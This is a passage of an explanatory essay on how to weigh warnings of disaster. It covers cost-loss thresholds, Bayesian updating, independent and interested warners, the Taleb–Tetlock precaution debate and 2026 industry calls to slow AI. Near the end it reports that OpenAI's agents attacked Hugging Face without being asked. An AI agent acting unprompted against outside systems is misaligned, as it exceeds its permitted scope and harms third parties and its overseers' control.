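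The rule also shows how many false alarms are worth tolerating. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, work this out for Aesop's shepherd boy. Six villagers who run up the hill lose an hour's work each, at $10 an hour, and a wolf would kill about three sheep worth $200 each. The threshold is $60 of lost work divided by $600 of sheep, or 10%, so the villagers, who gave up after two or three false alarms, should have kept coming even if 90% of the alarms were false.

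If people start ignoring warnings after false alarms, like the villagers in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", it can make sense to warn less often. In one of Roulston and Smith's models, where precautions cost almost nothing and people are more likely to comply when warnings are more reliable, the best policy is to warn only when the probability is above 58%. Forecasters who publish the probability don't have to guess how many false alarms their audience will tolerate.

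### Updating on a warning

A warning changes the odds of a disaster according to Bayes' rule:

*odds after the warning = odds before it × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it isn't)*

Suppose the danger has a 1% chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 99, and the warning is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The warning raises the odds to 2 to 99, or about 2%. If the precaution is justified above a threshold of 0.5%, the warning makes no difference, because 1% was already enough. If the precaution works only a third of the time, the threshold rises to 1.5% and the warning changes the decision.

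A full record supplies the ratio, which is the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate (the inverse of the noise-to-signal ratio). For the invented chemical inspectorate, it was about 17. Suppose protecting a plant for a year costs 1 and an accident costs 200. Over the 1,000 plant-years, protecting every plant would cost 1,000, and protecting none would cost 2,000. Protecting only the 40 under a warning would cost 840, including the four accidents the inspectorate missed, making it the cheapest policy even though 85% of the warnings were false. The absence of a warning was also useful, because it lowered a plant's estimated risk from 1% to 0.4%, just below the 0.5% threshold.

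Forecasters can raise their hit rate by warning more readily, but each warning is then weaker evidence. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, give rough figures for superforecasters at three levels of readiness to warn. The last two columns apply these figures to a danger with a 1% prior probability.

| Hit rate | False alarm rate | Ratio | Probability after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
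| **50%** | 16% | 3.1 | 3.1% |
| **84%** | 50% | 1.7 | 1.7% |
| **99%** | 90% | 1.1 | 1.1% |

These figures come from hypothetical curves based on questions where the event had a 10–90% chance of happening, so they may be too generous for catastrophes.

A warner must also be more reliable if the disaster is rarer. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) gives a formula for when heeding a warner saves money. If precautions are worth taking once the chance of disaster exceeds 0.5%, and the base rate is 0.1%, the warner's hit rate must be more than about 5 times the false alarm rate. If the base rate is 0.01%, it must be more than about 50 times. But this counts only average losses, and many people care more about avoiding a very bad outcome. In Stephenson's example of a hazard that strikes one day in 30, a false alarm rate of 8% minimises the average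 loss, while a rate of 23% minimises the loss in an unusually bad month.

Nobody has a ratio like this for AI catastrophes, and the gradings of AI warnings can't supply one.

### Specific, independent and costly warnings

A warning is strong evidence only if the warner would probably have kept quiet had there been no danger. Anyone can say that a dam is unsafe, but an engineer who says that water is seeping through a particular joint has probably looked at the joint, and other people can check it. If the engineer also risks being fired for speaking, the warning is even stronger evidence, because few people would take that risk over a dam they thought was sound.

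Several warnings are stronger evidence than one only if the warners reached their conclusions separately. Suppose ten people each issue a warning that is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. If they judged independently, their likelihood ratios multiply to 1,024 and raise a 1% prior probability to 91%, but if nine of them are repeating the first, the combined ratio is 2 and the probability rises only to 2%.

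Copied news stories are easy to mistake for independent reports. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported on 2 December 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on AI on the same day. Little more than an hour later, the same story was in Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) and AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Both relied on the original column, so the three articles amount to a single report.

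### Avoiding ruin or estimating its probability

The cost-loss rule gives strange results when the loss *L* is infinite. The threshold is then zero, so any affordable precaution is worthwhile against any danger that isn't impossible. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) accept something close to this for dangers of "ruin", meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and can't be undone, such as human extinction. They think anyone who proposes an action with a suspected risk of ruin should have to show that it is almost certainly safe.

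"The Precautionary Principle" argues that small risks of ruin add up. Someone who takes a 1 in 10,000 risk once will probably be fine, but someone who takes it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of ruin. The paper applies its principle narrowly, calling for severe limits on genetically modified crops because it holds that they could do harm worldwide, but treating the possible harm from nuclear energy as more limited and better understood.

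In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, written during the COVID-19 pandemic, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) argued that uncertainty is a reason to act sooner, just as a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill should get off before take-off. On this view, a warner's accuracy matters much less. They also objected to scoring warnings as forecasts, and called the use of forecasting tournaments to assess extreme risks a "masquerade". For example, when Anthony Fauci, a senior American health official, said in June 2020 that infections could reach 100,000 a day, he was describing what might happen if nobody acted.

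Tetlock and colleagues replied in 2022 that this kind of precaution depends on unstated probabilities. Taleb's group had conceded that some claims of risk, like some lawsuits, are frivolous. Tetlock's group argued that anyone who separates the frivolous claims from the serious ones is judging how likely they are. Without such judgments, they argued, people could block any technology, such as the Large Hadron Collider, by telling a frightening enough story about it. They also conceded that their methods for improving forecasts would probably help less as events become rarer, and that nobody knows at what point the methods stop helping.

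Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answered that being good at estimating the probability of a disaster says little about its size. Let *P(x)* be the probability that the loss is greater than *x*. The part of the expected loss that comes from events above a threshold *K* is

*K × P(K) + the sum of P(x) over all x above K*

where the sum is an integral. A tournament question about whether a pandemic will kill more than a million people asks only for *P(K)*. Suppose the answer is 1%, so the first term is 10,000 deaths. The second term depends on how quickly the probability falls for larger tolls. If doubling the toll divides the probability by eight, the second term adds 5,000 deaths. If doubling it only roughly halves the probability (divides it by 2.14), the second term adds 100,000. The same 1% can therefore go with very different expected tolls. Taleb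 and colleagues think the probability falls even more slowly for pandemics, in which case the formula gives an infinite answer. The true figure can't be infinite, because the number of people isn't, but the worst cases could account for most of it.

They also ask what difference it would make to refine the probability of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. Under the cost-loss rule, the change matters only for precautions with thresholds between those figures. Tetlock and colleagues have a better example, a president whose estimate of the probability of a pandemic rose from 1% to 10% in late 2019 because of intelligence briefings. Many precautions have thresholds in that range. Going from 1% to 10% would require evidence 11 times as likely if a pandemic was coming as if one was not, so the president would have good reason to ask about the briefers' track record.

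Taleb's side is right about severity, and right that ignorance doesn't justify waiting. Someone who can't decide between a risk of 0.01% and one of 2% should act on the average, about 1%, by the same reasoning as the correction for flawed reactor calculations. But Tetlock's side is right that the decision must also take probability into account. This is clearest when the precaution could itself cause ruin. If banning a technology could also lead to a global disaster, for example by leaving people defenceless against a pandemic, the rule "avoid ruin" doesn't help, and the only way to choose is to judge which disaster is more likely.

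### Are the probabilities of AI extinction too unreliable?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to governments using these estimates at all when making decisions. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways. One is to count similar past events, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Another is to calculate it from a reliable theory, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts, but there is no such theory for AI. The third is personal judgement, but in the 2022 tournament well-informed people's judgements differed by a factor of 100 or more.

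They don't think a good track record solves this, because being excellent at predicting elections doesn't show any skill at predicting extinction. They also argue that scoring can't detect people who exaggerate small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better score, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts from each with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

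Those numbers are so large because the judge compares average scores over all events, and most are ordinary events where luck affects the scores far more than the difference between the forecasters does. A judge could instead look only at the occasions when the second forecaster said 1%. If the true probabilities were around one in a million, about 300 such forecasts with no event would be enough to reject 1%, by the rule of three. Finding 300 independent events that resemble an AI catastrophe is the harder problem, so their point about the lack of similar events is the stronger one.

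Estimates of extinction risk from AI may be too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Published estimates also anchor later ones. If these effects shape the estimates, a survey of a thousand researchers provides far fewer than a thousand independent opinions.

Their last argument is about legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and experts' guess of 10% isn't one. They recommend policies that would help across a range of possible risks, and they oppose restricting AI development because they think restrictions would probably make extinction more likely.

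A reader commented below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader added that policies should also work well if the risk is high. This is a strong reply to the essay's conclusion about restrictions, though it doesn't make estimates of the risk any more reliable.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Hickman, who discloses working for the forecasting site Metaculus, defends using probabilities in policy. According to a summary posted with it, stated probabilities let people track who is accurate about AI progress, and they can be used alongside scenarios. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree about progress, since they support forecasts of AI milestones. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the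 basics of Bayesian reasoning, although they accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events and object only to basing policy on P(doom) estimates.

Methods for modeling AI risk were still immature in 2026. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Union's code of practice tells AI companies to use "state of the art" methods, but that there is no consensus on what those are. Most work on catastrophic AI risk still doesn't use numbers.

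A government that rejects a precaution justified by any risk above 0.5% is acting as if the risk were lower, even if it refuses to use a number. But it can check how much disagreement about the risk matters to its decision. In the 2023 debate about AI, the median concerned participant ended at 20% and the median sceptic at 0.12%. Both should support a precaution with a threshold of 0.1% and oppose one with a threshold of 30%. They would disagree about one with a threshold of 0.5%, but evidence about four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't would be enough to change the sceptic's mind.

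### Warners who stand to gain

Suppose a bridge has a 1% chance of being dangerous. An independent inspector would raise the alarm 40% of the time if it were dangerous and 10% if it were sound. A contractor who would be paid for the repairs would raise the alarm 90% of the time if it were dangerous and 80% if it were sound. The inspector's alarm raises the probability of danger to 3.9%, while the contractor's raises it only to 1.1%.

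The contractor's motive makes the warning nearly worthless as evidence, so someone who learns of the motive should return to their earlier estimate of about 1%. They should not conclude that the bridge is sound, because the motive doesn't make it any safer. If the contractor also has photographs of a cracked girder, they are as good as anyone else's once somebody has checked that they are genuine.

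### The 2026 calls to slow AI development

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune 2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), and the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz 2026). In November, Amodei proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, outside testing and limits on using AI to build better AI, though he still opposes a pause (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

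Critics from different political camps replied that this would suit the companies. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to serve themselves. Political Wire suggested the companies might want to keep out new competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

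Warnings about AI can both help and hurt the companies. Rules that are expensive to follow would hurt small rivals more, and a warning that AI may become unstoppable also makes the companies' products sound powerful. But such warnings can frighten customers and lead to laws that the companies can't control, so it is hard to say how likely Amodei would be to call for a slowdown if he saw no danger. One can reasonably treat his call as weaker evidence than the same statement from someone with nothing to gain, but stronger evidence than the bridge contractor's.

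A warning deserves more weight when a company makes it about its own product. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". That includes OpenAI, and a company that only wanted to handicap its rivals would have little reason to include itself.

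Sacks proposed a test in September. He told the companies to slow down by themselves and ask for nothing in return, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). A company that did so would give up money, which would make its warning much more convincing. But a company that doesn't slow down isn't necessarily insincere. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that no company can risk slowing down alone. If one stops, its rivals carry on, so it loses its position and the danger hardly changes. So a company that sincerely feared a catastrophe might behave much like one that didn't, at least until everyone had to slow down.

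Smaller sacrifices are still informative. Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators access similar to its employees', and Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Outsiders can check the commitment more easily than Amodei's claim. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* compares his warnings with his proposals and argues that his plan to start with transparency laws and add binding rules later would be too slow if powerful AI is one or two years away, as he says. His November proposals are stricter, which partly answers this criticism.

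The number of people making these calls is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the 1,200 employees work at a few companies and read the same research, and the other chief executives were responding to Amodei's essay. Both groups do have one advantage over outside commentators, because they see their companies' systems before the public does.

Readers can assess some of the evidence in a warning without trusting the person who gives it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down: AI now does much of the work of building its successors, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Outsiders can investigate both claims, and the attack happened whether or not Anthropic benefits from talking about it.

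A government still has to decide whether the precaution is worth its cost. One of the November proposals is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. Suppose this sets back AI's benefits by 90 days, and that AI would have saved 20 million lives a year, so the delay costs about five million lives. If the catastrophe would kill all 8.3 billion people, and the delay removed the whole risk, the threshold would be 0.06%. If the delay removed a tenth of the risk, the threshold would be 0.6%, and if it removed a hundredth, 6%. (These numbers are invented, and they leave out future generations and the possibility that a less careful country gets ahead.)

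On these assumptions, someone who puts the risk at 20% should support the delay if it removes at least 0.3% of that risk, while someone who puts it at 0.12% should support the delay only if it removes about half. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones of that time. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He may be right, but a year or two is much longer than 90 days, and nobody has yet measured how much safer either delay would make AI.
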